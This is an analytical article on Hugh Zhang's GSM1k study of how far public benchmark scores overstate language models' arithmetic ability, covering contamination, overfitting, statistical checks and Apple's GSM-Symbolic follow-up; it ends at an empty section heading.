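# Hugh Zhang on benchmark overfitting and the measurement of AI progress

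## Hugh Zhang's claims and the test he built

Hugh Zhang is an AI researcher who in 2024 led a study of how much public test scores overstate the abilities of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers compare these models largely by their scores on standard tests. Many of those tests are on the open internet, where developers also collect training text, so a high score may reflect skill, earlier exposure to the questions, or both. Zhang's team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, tried to tell these apart by writing a new version of a popular arithmetic test and giving both versions to the same models.

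On his homepage, as of April 2026, Zhang traces his interest in AI to watching AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. He co-founded The Gradient, a digital magazine about AI, and in 2019 co-wrote a paper on how to measure the quality and diversity of machine-written text together. According to the biography on Scale AI's page for his talk, *Unmasking LLM Performance* (2026), he helped make CICERO, the first agent to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level. He was a PhD candidate at Harvard under David Parkes before he joined Scale AI. By April 2026 he had left for a "stealth AI startup", which his homepage does not name.

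### Contamination and overfitting

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Its test set contains the questions that determine a model's score, and the model should not have seen them in training. Two things can go wrong, and an invented example shows the difference between them.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about railway timetables, and three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each answer 90% of them correctly. Someone then writes 1,000 new questions that are exactly as hard. Ash, whose training data included a web page with all the old questions and answers, drops to 70%. Birch trained on the same page but reads timetables well enough to score 90% again. Cedar drops to 82%. Its training data contained none of the old questions, but its developers wrote thousands of practice questions in the same style and released the one of forty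 trial versions that did best on the benchmark.

Data contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Overfitting, as the word is used in this debate, is scoring higher on a particular benchmark than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, whatever the cause. Ash is both contaminated and overfitted, but Birch is only contaminated and Cedar is only overfitted. The gap between a model's scores on the benchmark and on the new questions measures overfitting and is at best indirect evidence of contamination.

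The example also assumes that the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones. If they had been harder, Birch would have scored lower too, and an observer would have called it overfitted.

### The thread of May 2024

Zhang announced the study in a thread on X on 2 May 2024. Reduced to a sentence each, his claims were these:

1. The questions of public tests end up in the training data of language models.
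2. The ideal remedy is a private test set, one that its makers do not publish.
3. Models differ widely in how much they overfit.
4. Contamination is only part of the cause of overfitting.
5. An overfitted model can still reason well.

What he said about the extent and causes of overfitting stands or falls with the comparison between the old test and the new one.

The old test was GSM8k, short for "grade school math". Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 word problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, but the models of 2021 could not. Extrapolating from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on the training problems, Cobbe and colleagues estimated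 that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to get 80% right, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had. By June 2024, top models had reported scores above 95%, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). In the meantime, the problems and their worked solutions had been on GitHub, where any web crawler could collect them.

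### The ImageNet precedent

Zhang and colleagues name a 2019 study of image recognition as a major inspiration. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets to check results on two benchmarks: ImageNet, in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the smaller CIFAR-10, which has ten. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often using the test scores to tune their models. Many people suspected that some of the reported progress applied only to those particular images.

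The team copied the original procedures as closely as it could. For ImageNet, it collected 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, it took 2,000 images from the same larger collection the original makers had used, and two graduate students on the team did the work of the original student labelers. The team then tested about a decade's worth of models on the new sets.

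Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equal to roughly five years of progress in the field. Yet the rankings hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, though its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the ImageNet leader dropped only to third. The new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points.

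To work out what had caused the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Write L for a model's error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the wider pools of images from which the two sets come. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The bracket with S and D is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on the old test has inflated the model's score through overfitting. The bracket with D and D′ is the distribution gap, a systematic difference between the old and new pools of images. The remainder is random sampling error, which is about one percentage point in either direction for 10,000 images.

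For a single model, nobody can separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but comparing many models gives some evidence. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost more. Instead they lost less. On both benchmarks, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one (1.69 points on CIFAR-10).

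That left the images themselves. Mechanical Turk workers had looked at grids of photographs and selected those that showed a given object. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different rule for each, and checked the labels in all three by hand.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
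|---|---|---|
| Match the original ImageNet frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected photographs per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A seemingly minor choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, more than the whole reported drop. The team therefore attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. They did not rule out every kind of overfitting, because the line would look the same if tuning had caused about the same drop in accuracy for every model.

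Later work strengthened the suspicion that the remake was harder than the original. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the selection frequencies again and corrected for a statistical bias in how the new set had been matched to the old. Only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A careful team had tried to copy a test and documented every step, but still produced a harder one. Anyone who reads a drop on a new test as overfitting therefore has to show that the new test is not harder than the old one.

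### Writing GSM1k

The new arithmetic test is called GSM1k. On his homepage, Zhang writes, "We clone GSM8k to measure dataset contamination." Human annotators wrote all of the problems. For each task, an annotator saw three problems from GSM8k and wrote a new one of similar difficulty, with a worked solution and a positive whole number as the answer. Annotators could not paraphrase the examples or reuse a setting from their own earlier problems, such as a trip to the grocery store. They were also forbidden to use chatbots and could be removed from the project if they did. The annotators all worked in the United States and earned $20 to $25 an hour. Scale AI paid them about $180,000 in total, including for checks, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set.

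The ban on chatbots was meant to keep out traces of training data, which a model may leave in a test it helps to write. It also departed from how GSM8k was made. Cobbe and colleagues had let the contractors who wrote GSM8k use sample questions from GPT-3 unchanged, modify them or ignore them. Unlike the ImageNet remake, GSM1k therefore imitates the finished test more than the process used to write it.

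Two problems that Zhang and colleagues print side by side illustrate how similar the two tests are. In the GSM8k problem, James writes three-page letters to two friends twice a week, and the reader has to find how many pages he writes in a year (624). In the GSM1k problem, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each and wants a profit of $24, and the reader has to find the price per share at which he should sell ($44).

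The team matched difficulty by the number of steps in the solution. GSM8k's solutions mark calculations with tags, which let OpenAI's models use a calculator, and the team estimated the number of steps by counting these tags with a program. To get a four-step problem, for example, it showed the annotator three GSM8k problems with an estimated four steps and asked for another. It requested problems of each length in the same proportions as in GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues concede that this measure is rough, because solutions vary in format and a problem with more steps is not always harder. Cobbe and colleagues had also warned that the tags, which were inserted by a mixture of fixed rules and a language model, were quite often missing from lines that should have had them.

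The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Trusted reviewers checked them for correctness, format and grade school level, and a separate group then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution. The team discarded any problem where the new answer differed from the intended one, which left 1,419. An internal audit team at Scale AI then cut the set to 1,375.

The team made its last cut based on the size of the answers. Language models do worse with large numbers even when the reasoning is the same, and the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones. The team discarded problems until it had matched the two distributions as closely as it could, which left 1,205 problems. The first version of the paper, which Zhang's thread announced, gives the final count as 1,250. The team kept the finished set private.

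The second solving removed about a third of the problems the annotators had written, far more than any other step. Some of those problems were no doubt faulty, but others may only have been hard enough that one of two competent adults made a mistake. OpenAI's contractors had also re-solved the GSM8k problems, but they repaired some of the disputed ones. If the stricter filter affected difficulty at all, it probably made GSM1k a little easier than GSM8k, which would cause the test to understate overfitting.

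### Whether the two sets match

Zhang and colleagues ran three checks. In the first, they showed 19 annotators who had not written any problems sets of five, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for picking out the GSM1k problem. The annotators succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference of about 22 correct picks could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the problems look alike but weaker evidence that they are equally hard, since problems that read the same can differ in where solvers make mistakes.

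The second check compared the difficulty of the two sets. Fourteen annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, for a reward that rose with the number solved. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, and the authors concluded that GSM1k was comparable in difficulty and perhaps slightly easier. The higher GSM1k average is reassuring, but the sample is small. The annotators solved about 57 problems in total from GSM8k and 61 from GSM1k, and the standard deviations (0.93 and 1.11) are several times the difference between the averages. The check might well miss it if GSM1k problems took a tenth longer to solve than GSM8k problems.

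A human solve rate would also miss some differences in difficulty, because a new test can evidently be harder for machines while remaining about as easy for people. When Recht and colleagues tested human accuracy on CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for the models gave people no significant trouble. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, found something similar with five trained labelers. On object classes, people beat the best model by 4 points on the original ImageNet and by 11 on the remake.

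The third check is the right one in principle, because it uses models trained on data from before GSM8k was published. Zhang and his colleagues ran two such models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, and found minimal differences between their scores on the two sets. Unfortunately, models that old can barely do arithmetic, so their scores cannot show whether one set is harder than the other. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 0.9% on GSM8k and 0.7% on GSM1k, or about twelve right answers against eight.

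The paper's full results include one more case of this kind, which the paper does not discuss as a check. Pythia-12b was trained on the Pile, a collection of text that predates the wide circulation of GSM8k. It scored 3.6% on GSM8k and 2.5% on GSM1k. With a different prompt, it scored 4.9% and 3.0%, respectively. Taken at face value, this would mean GSM1k is slightly harder for an uncontaminated model, but one model scoring near the bottom of the scale is weak evidence.

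The main results are better evidence that the two tests match in difficulty. If GSM1k were simply harder, every model would score lower on it, as happened with the new ImageNet, but some models lost up to 8 points and others lost nothing. Uneven losses alone are not enough to show this, because stronger models also lost less on the new ImageNet. Models with similar original scores provide stronger evidence. Of two models that scored just above 80% on GSM8k, one lost 7 points on the new problems and the other gained 2, which a general difference in difficulty does not easily explain.

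A subtler mismatch remains possible. Zhang and his co-authors describe the two sets as "only highly similar, but not identically distributed". This matters in practice because researchers still use GSM1k to look for contamination, as in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *Excess Separability* (2026) lists explanations for a score gap that the original checks leave open, including that GSM1k is harder in some unmatched respect, or that models have overfitted to GSM8k's conventions of phrasing rather than memorised its problems. It proposes an independent audit that would measure how well incidental features of the problems, rather than any trace of memory in the model, tell the two sets apart. An accuracy near 0.5, or chance, would mean that the matching had worked.

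## What the gap shows about overfitting and contamination

Zhang's claims about overfitting rest on an argument in four steps:

1. GSM8k and GSM1k are equally hard.
2. Some models do worse on GSM1k.
3. The GSM8k scores of those models therefore overstate how well they solve problems of this kind.
4. Leaked test problems are one cause.

The checks on how well the sets match leave some doubt about the first step, but any mismatch they missed would be too small to explain why some models lose so much more accuracy than others. The remaining steps depend on whether the gaps are real and whether any evidence links them to leaked text.

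### How large the gaps are

In the first version of the paper (May 2024), Phi-3-mini-4k, a small model from Microsoft, solved 78.2% of GSM8k and 68.4% of GSM1k, a striking gap of 9.8 points. Even a model equally good at both sets would rarely get the same score on each, so Zhang and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test to compare the gap with the differences that chance usually produces.

The percentages correspond to about 1,031 right answers out of 1,319 and 855 out of 1,250. If the model were equally good at both sets, the best estimate of its accuracy would come from pooling them:

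p = (1,031 + 855) / (1,319 + 1,250) = 0.734

The standard error, or typical size of a chance difference between the two scores, is then

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/1,319 + 1/1,250)] = 0.01744

and the test statistic is the gap divided by the standard error:

z = (0.7817 − 0.6840) / 0.01744 = 5.60

Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in 50 million tries. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a small model trained specifically for mathematics, had the largest gap in that version. Its score fell from 74.5% to 61.1% (z = 7.32).

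The test can rule out only luck, since z would have been just as high if GSM1k had been harder than GSM8k. Testing more models also makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. The final version of the paper (November 2024) lists 63 models under the standard prompt, and 17 of them did better on GSM8k with a z above 1.96, the usual cutoff. Luck alone would produce one or two. Only Math-Shepherd, Yi-6B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct still pass under a Bonferroni correction, which raises the cutoff to allow for 63 separate tests. This is good evidence that a sizeable group of models scored higher on GSM8k than on new problems, but weaker evidence about most of the individual models in that group.

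The p-values printed in the final tables are half as large as they should be. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as two-tailed, meaning that it counts differences in either direction, but the printed values match a one-tailed test. Phi-3-mini-4k, for example, has a printed p-value of 0.009, where a two-tailed test gives 0.017. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the printed values give 22 overfitted models instead of 17.

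Results within a model family add some support. All six Phi models in the final table did better on GSM8k than on GSM1k, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so these are not six independent pieces of evidence, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap in the same direction every time.

### How much depends on the prompt

A model's score depends on the prompt. In the standard setup, the team put five worked examples, drawn at random from GSM8k's training problems, before each problem. An alternative prompt used eight examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format. In the first version of the paper, the alternative prompt cut the average gap by about one percentage point, but some models' gaps changed far more. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for both versions. A minus sign means the model did better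 on GSM1k.

| Model | May 2024, standard prompt | May 2024, alternative prompt | November 2024, standard prompt | November 2024, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 13.4 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 9.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 9.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 7.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
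| deepseek-math-7b-rl | −2.2 | 10.8 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

In the first version, Zhang and colleagues suggested that examples from GSM8k are more likely to activate the "memorization" portion of a model. On this view, Mixtral-8x22B, a large model from the French company Mistral, partly recalled GSM8k when given problems from the same source, but had to work out the answers to other problems. They offered this as a hypothesis and noted that nobody could confirm the cause without details such as the training data.

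Memorization cannot explain the result for deepseek-math-7b-rl, which scored higher on the new problems than on GSM8k. In the paper's first version, the model solved 18.5% of GSM8k with the standard prompt and 75.4% with the alternative one. Changing the examples in a prompt does not remove most of a model's ability to do arithmetic, so the standard prompt probably led it to write answers that the scoring program could not read. The program took the last number in each response and compared it with the correct answer as a string, so "24.0" did not match 24, and a correct solution could be marked wrong if a closing remark contained another number. Since the model can solve three quarters of the problems, comparing two scores near 20% is weak evidence about whether it overfit.

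Answer format affects the gap only if it lowers a model's score more on one set than on the other. To check this, the team had people extract the answers of 11 models by hand for the final version. Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, rose from 80.2% to 95.5% on GSM8k and from 82.5% to 95.2% on GSM1k, so its apparent 2.3-point advantage on the new problems disappeared. Scale AI attributes such jumps in score to "chattiness" in the notes to its *Math* leaderboard, which uses answers extracted by hand. CodeLlama 34B Instruct was the only one of the 11 with a large gap to begin with, and its gap narrowed from 4.9 points to 4.7.

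That is reassuring, but the team had chosen these models for a leaderboard of top performers. The hand check included neither Math-Shepherd nor any Phi model, so it does not rule out the format explanation for most of the models that looked overfitted.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the source of the examples mattered. They replaced the examples in the alternative prompt with two different selections of GSM8k problems in the same format. If the source alone explained the smaller gaps, the larger ones should have returned. The results varied considerably, even between the two selections, although the researchers judged that the general pattern held. They also varied the number of GSM8k examples from one to ten for the most overfitted families and found a gap at almost every setting. Overfitting in these families therefore does not depend on one particular prompt, although the size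 of a single model's gap often does. Math-Shepherd is the most convincing case in the table because its gap barely changes with the prompt.

### From 13 points to 8

The largest reported drop was 13 percentage points in the first version, for Math-Shepherd in May, and 8 points in the final version, for Yi-6B-Chat in November. The share of models with a z above 1.96 fell from 34 of 69 to 17 of 63.

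In between, GSM1k had shrunk by 45 problems, the list of models had changed, and the team had kept querying commercial models until July 2024. The team had also raised the limit on answer length from 256 tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) to 1,000, because the old limit had cut some models off before they finished their working. The hand-checked answers were also new, but they formed a separate test and did not change the main table.

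Zhang and colleagues do not say which of these changes shrank the gaps. Between the two versions, Mixtral-8x22B's score hardly moved on GSM8k (from 77.0% to 76.7%) but rose from 67.7% to 74.8% on GSM1k. The removal of 45 problems cannot fully explain Mixtral's rise on GSM1k, because even if the model had failed all 45, removing them would have raised its score only to 70.2%.

Whatever the reason, Mixtral-8x22B's apparent overfitting fell from 9.2 points to 2.0 without any change in its training. The November figures are the ones to cite. The size of the drop is also a reason not to read much into a gap of three or four points for a single model.

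### Looking for leaked problems

To look directly for leaked test problems, the team measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test set. Earlier research had suggested that models assign higher probabilities to text they have seen in training. The measure is the log-likelihood per character:

(1/c) Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub><i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is a token, p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub><i</sub>) is the probability the model gives it given all the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters in the text. Suppose a problem has 100 characters in 25 tokens. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.5 scores −0.17. A model that predicts the text well and gives each token 0.9 scores −0.03, and one that recalls it perfectly would score zero. The team divided by the number of characters because models split text into tokens differently.

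Models with higher log-likelihoods per character tended to have larger gaps. Each extra point of gap was associated with an increase of about 0.012 in the log-likelihood. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that partial memorisation of the test set caused some of the overfitting.

The strength of the relationship depends on what 0.36 means. The authors call it Spearman's r² in the abstract and Spearman's rank correlation in the analysis. The rank correlation compares the models' order by log-likelihood with their order by gap, and runs from −1 to 1. If 0.36 is the correlation, its square is 0.13, and one ordering accounts for about 13% of the variation in the other. If 0.36 is already the square, the correlation is 0.6 and the share is 36%. The reported p-value of 0.03 fits the first reading better. A correlation of 0.36 would reach that p-value with about 36 models, while 0.6 would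 need only 13, and the study included dozens of models open enough to test in this way.

The exceptions are more informative than the average. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest log-likelihood of all the models and Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, had the highest, yet their gaps were almost the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps and a fairly low log-likelihood. Zhang and his coauthors guess that its training leaked the solutions without the problems. Its developers had trained a reward model, a program that scores another model's work, on synthetic data about individual solution steps, and the reward model may have passed on the correct chains of reasoning for GSM8k.

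The Llemma models, by contrast, had high log-likelihoods and minimal gaps. Their developers published the training data and reported finding a very small number of GSM8k examples in it. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a model can be trained on test problems without overfitting, because the contamination was found directly in the data rather than inferred from probabilities.

The measure has its own weaknesses. A model may assign GSM8k a high probability because it predicts text well in general, or because it has trained on other problems in the same style. The team could have controlled for this by subtracting each model's log-likelihood on GSM1k, which no model had seen, but the published analysis uses GSM8k alone. A low value does not rule out contamination either. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which masked,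 altered or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as clean data. A model trained on reworded GSM8k problems could therefore score higher without assigning the original wording an especially high probability.

Detection has become harder since 2024, because developers now do much more training after a model has learned to predict text. According to the same survey, training on human feedback erases the usual likelihood signals. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors did little better than random guessing at finding contamination from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives rewards for good answers. The paper introduces Self-Critique, a method based on the observation that a model's outputs settle into a few narrow patterns after such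 training. Its AUC, a standard measure of how well a detector separates seen from unseen examples, was up to 30% higher than that of the older methods.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a further problem with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Their developers do not publish the reasoning used in training, so outside testers can look only for the questions and final answers. A fresh test needs no access to probabilities or training data, so it can show that a score is inflated even when nobody can identify the cause.

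### Causes other than leaked problems

Because of the exceptions, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably not the full explanation. They suggest that developers may overfit indirectly, by using benchmark scores to choose among trial versions of a model or by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark.

A single round of choosing the highest-scoring version of a model could explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of seven. A model that can solve 75% of problems like those in GSM8k will typically score within about 1.2 points of that on 1,319 problems. If a developer makes forty equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, luck alone will put that version about 2.6 points above its true level. In practice the boost would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems. Many rounds, in which developers also choose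 data and training methods by the same score, could add more.

Selection of this kind is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The authors saw this in several lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Many of these did substantially worse on GSM1k, which suggested to the authors that they were "primarily gaming the GSM8k benchmark". "Gaming" is a stronger claim than the data support, because a ranking favours models that happen to do well on its particular questions, and some of the leaders would score lower on a new test even if every developer had been scrupulous.

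Training on similar data probably has the larger effect, and it need not involve misconduct. A model trained on GSM8k's published training problems learns arithmetic, but it may also learn how GSM8k's writers phrase questions or set traps, which helps less on problems by other writers. Such training could produce a gap without any leak. It would also raise the log-likelihood of the test problems, because they share the same style, so even the correlation between log-likelihood and the gap is ambiguous evidence that the test set itself leaked.

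Whether this counts as contamination depends partly on the definition. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, treats a model as contaminated if it has been exposed to "the evaluation distribution", meaning data of the same kind as the test, even if the developer intended it. By that definition, much of what Zhang's team lists as an alternative to contamination would count as contamination. His claim that contamination is only part of the cause is strongest under a narrower definition that covers only test questions and close copies of them.

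GSM1k cannot detect practice that carries over to new problems. A developer who trains a model on a million assorted word problems will raise its scores on both GSM8k and GSM1k and leave no gap. That is fine if the score is meant to measure skill at grade school arithmetic, but anyone who reads it as a sign of general reasoning ability can be misled as badly as by leaked test questions. A fairer comparison of reasoning ability would first give every model the same practice.

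## Which models Zhang thought could reason

In the work of Zhang's team, a model can reason if it can solve new problems of a kind it already knows. A model that had only memorised the answers to GSM8k would score close to zero on GSM1k, because it would have to guess a whole number for each answer. A score well above zero is therefore evidence that a model can reason in this sense, even if it is overfitted.

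A model that solves the problems meets the definition whether it works step by step from the facts given or adapts a solution it has seen for a similar problem. The definition also doesn't require a model to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8k examples, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can handle grade school word problems.

### The verdicts of May 2024

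In his thread, Zhang reported almost no overfitting in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, and he praised Meta's open Llama 2 family. He thought the Phi and Mistral models had overfitted but were still capable. Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's chief executive, more bluntly divided the families into those that overfit and those that did not.

The figures for the leading commercial models support Zhang. The final paper covers twelve GPT, Claude and Gemini models (excluding GPT-2), and none has a gap above 0.9 points under the standard prompt. The April 2024 release of Gemini 1.5 Pro fits less well under the alternative prompt, where it solved 90.8% of GSM8k and 87.3% of GSM1k, a gap of 3.5 points. One gap of that size is not surprising among more than a hundred comparisons across the two prompts, and the May release of the same model did slightly better on GSM1k.

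Zhang and colleagues first used Phi-3-mini-4k as evidence that overfitted models can reason. It scored almost 10 points lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8k, but it still solved 68% of them, about as many as dbrx-instruct, which has almost 35 times as many parameters. The final version of the paper instead uses Phi-2, which dropped 6 points but still solved just over half of GSM1k. Math-Shepherd is a better example than either, because it had the second-largest drop in the final table yet solved 75.4% of the new problems, slightly more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.0%. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, but its GSM1k score was still about four fifths of its GSM8k score.

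This is the best supported of Zhang's claims. It doesn't require the two sets to be equally hard, because it depends only on the GSM1k score, and no model can solve three quarters of a set of unseen problems by reciting memorized answers. The comparisons with larger models are weaker evidence, because a small model may match a large one on arithmetic after more training on it.

The praise for the Llama family could mislead someone choosing a particular model, because Llama 2 deserved it but Llama-3-8B may not have. In the final table, the three sizes of Llama 2 have gaps of 2.5, −1.1 and 0.8 points, all within the range of chance. Llama-3-8B had a gap of 5.7 points in the first version of the paper and 5.4 in the last, and the final paper lists "some models in the Llama family" alongside Phi and Mistral as apparently overfitted.

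### Stronger reasoning or cleaner data

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps of frontier models, the most capable at the time. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8k, or their developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully.

The authors lean towards the first explanation because of Mistral Large, then Mistral's strongest model, which they describe as the only one in its family with no signs of overfitting. They argue that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone, so the model had more likely learned to solve such problems.

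The argument was stronger in May than in November. In the first version, all nine of the other Mistral models did better on GSM8k than on the new problems, and six of the gaps were statistically significant at the usual cutoff. In the final version, all nine gaps are still positive, but only Mistral Medium's is significant. Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct now does about as well as Mistral Large on the new problems (84.6% against 85.4%), but it has a gap of 2.6 points and Mistral Large has none. If strength alone removed overfitting, the two gaps should be about equal. A difference of this size could be due to chance, but so could much of the difference between Mistral Large and the other Mistral models.

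The paper's table allows a broader test. If stronger reasoning shrinks the gap, the larger model in a family should usually have the smaller gap. The figures below are gaps in percentage points under the standard prompt.

| Smaller and larger model | May 2024, smaller | May 2024, larger | November 2024, smaller | November 2024, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 5.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
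| Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x22B | 2.9 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi-6B-Chat and Yi-34B-Chat | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B | 1.3 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-70B | 0.2 | 5.9 | −0.7 | 2.4 |

In May, Llama 3 fitted the prediction, but Mistral contradicted it by a wide margin. By November, Mistral was no longer a counterexample. Gemma and CodeLlama still contradict the prediction, but their smaller models solved only 18.5% and 12.6% of GSM8k, so they cannot have memorised many of its answers. The final figures slightly favour the first explanation.

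There is also an arithmetical reason to expect smaller gaps from stronger models. Suppose a model can solve a share a of problems of this kind and has memorised the answers to a share m of the GSM8k test set, easy and hard problems alike. It gets the memorised problems right in any case, so memory helps only with those it could not have solved:

GSM8k score = a + m(1 − a)

gap = m(1 − a)

If m is 20%, a model that can solve half the problems has a gap of 10 points, and one that can solve 90% has a gap of 2. Real memorisation is messier, but the arithmetic shows that two equally contaminated models can have very different gaps, which fits the authors' view that ability can hide contamination. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of clean data, though the results don't rule out that frontier developers were also more careful.

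### What a gap near zero can hide

Even a measured gap of exactly zero leaves room for some overfitting. Take a model that solves about 90% of both sets. The standard error of the gap, calculated as in the significance test described earlier, is

SE = √[0.9 × 0.1 × (1/1,319 + 1/1,205)] = 0.0120

and 1.96 times this is 0.023. A measured gap below about 2.3 points is therefore indistinguishable from zero. The test would also miss a true gap of 2.3 points about half the time, and the true gap would have to be about 3.3 points for the test to catch it four times out of five.

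A model that scores 90% has only 10 points left to gain, so by the formula above it could have memorized nearly a quarter of the test answers before its gap reached the 2.3-point cutoff. Averaging over many frontier models is of limited help, because they all answered the same two sets of problems and an unlucky draw of problems would affect them all.

The other limit is that GSM1k may be slightly easier than GSM8k, as the human solvers' results suggested. If it is one point easier for a model, one point of real overfitting would produce no gap between the model's two scores. Zhang and colleagues took the Claude models' higher scores on GSM1k as consistent with an easier test, although hand-checking the answers later removed that advantage for Claude 3 Opus. The results rule out large overfitting in the best models of 2024, but not overfitting of a point or two.

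### Apple's altered problems

On his homepage, Zhang still sums up the study as "frontier models show strong generalization". The most prominent evidence against that view came from Apple in October 2024. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. By that definition, a correct answer does not show that a model reasoned, because the model might have copied the steps from similar problems in its training data.

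They turned 100 problems from the GSM8k test set into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and added rules to keep each answer a whole number. A problem about a girl who shares 24 sweets among 6 friends, for instance, could become one about a boy who shares 35 among 7. They generated 50 versions from each template, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt.

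For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the scores on the new sets. The team suggested contamination as one explanation. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding steps to a problem lowered it further. Different numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, although the team chose ranges close to the originals to prevent this.

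Scores also varied between sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, which the paper presented as a sign of fragile reasoning. Luck could produce much of that spread. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 16 points. Luck produces less spread if some problems are reliably easy and others reliably hard, but a wide spread is still weak evidence about how a model reasons.

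For the best models, this part of the study matches Zhang's results. GPT-4o's drop on Apple's versions was negligible, and its gap on GSM1k was 0.2 points. The results differ for Llama 3 8B, which lost almost nothing on Apple's versions but 5 or 6 points on GSM1k. The tests measure different things, since a template changes the details of an old problem, while GSM1k's writers had to invent new ones. Zhang and colleagues had already objected that tests built by varying numbers cover only a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

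Apple's second experiment is harder to reconcile with Zhang's verdict. The team added to each problem a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Every model's accuracy fell, by up to 65%. Even GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Showing the models several worked examples of the same question, or of others with irrelevant clauses, did not fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns, and hypothesized that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

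### Running the irrelevant-clause test again

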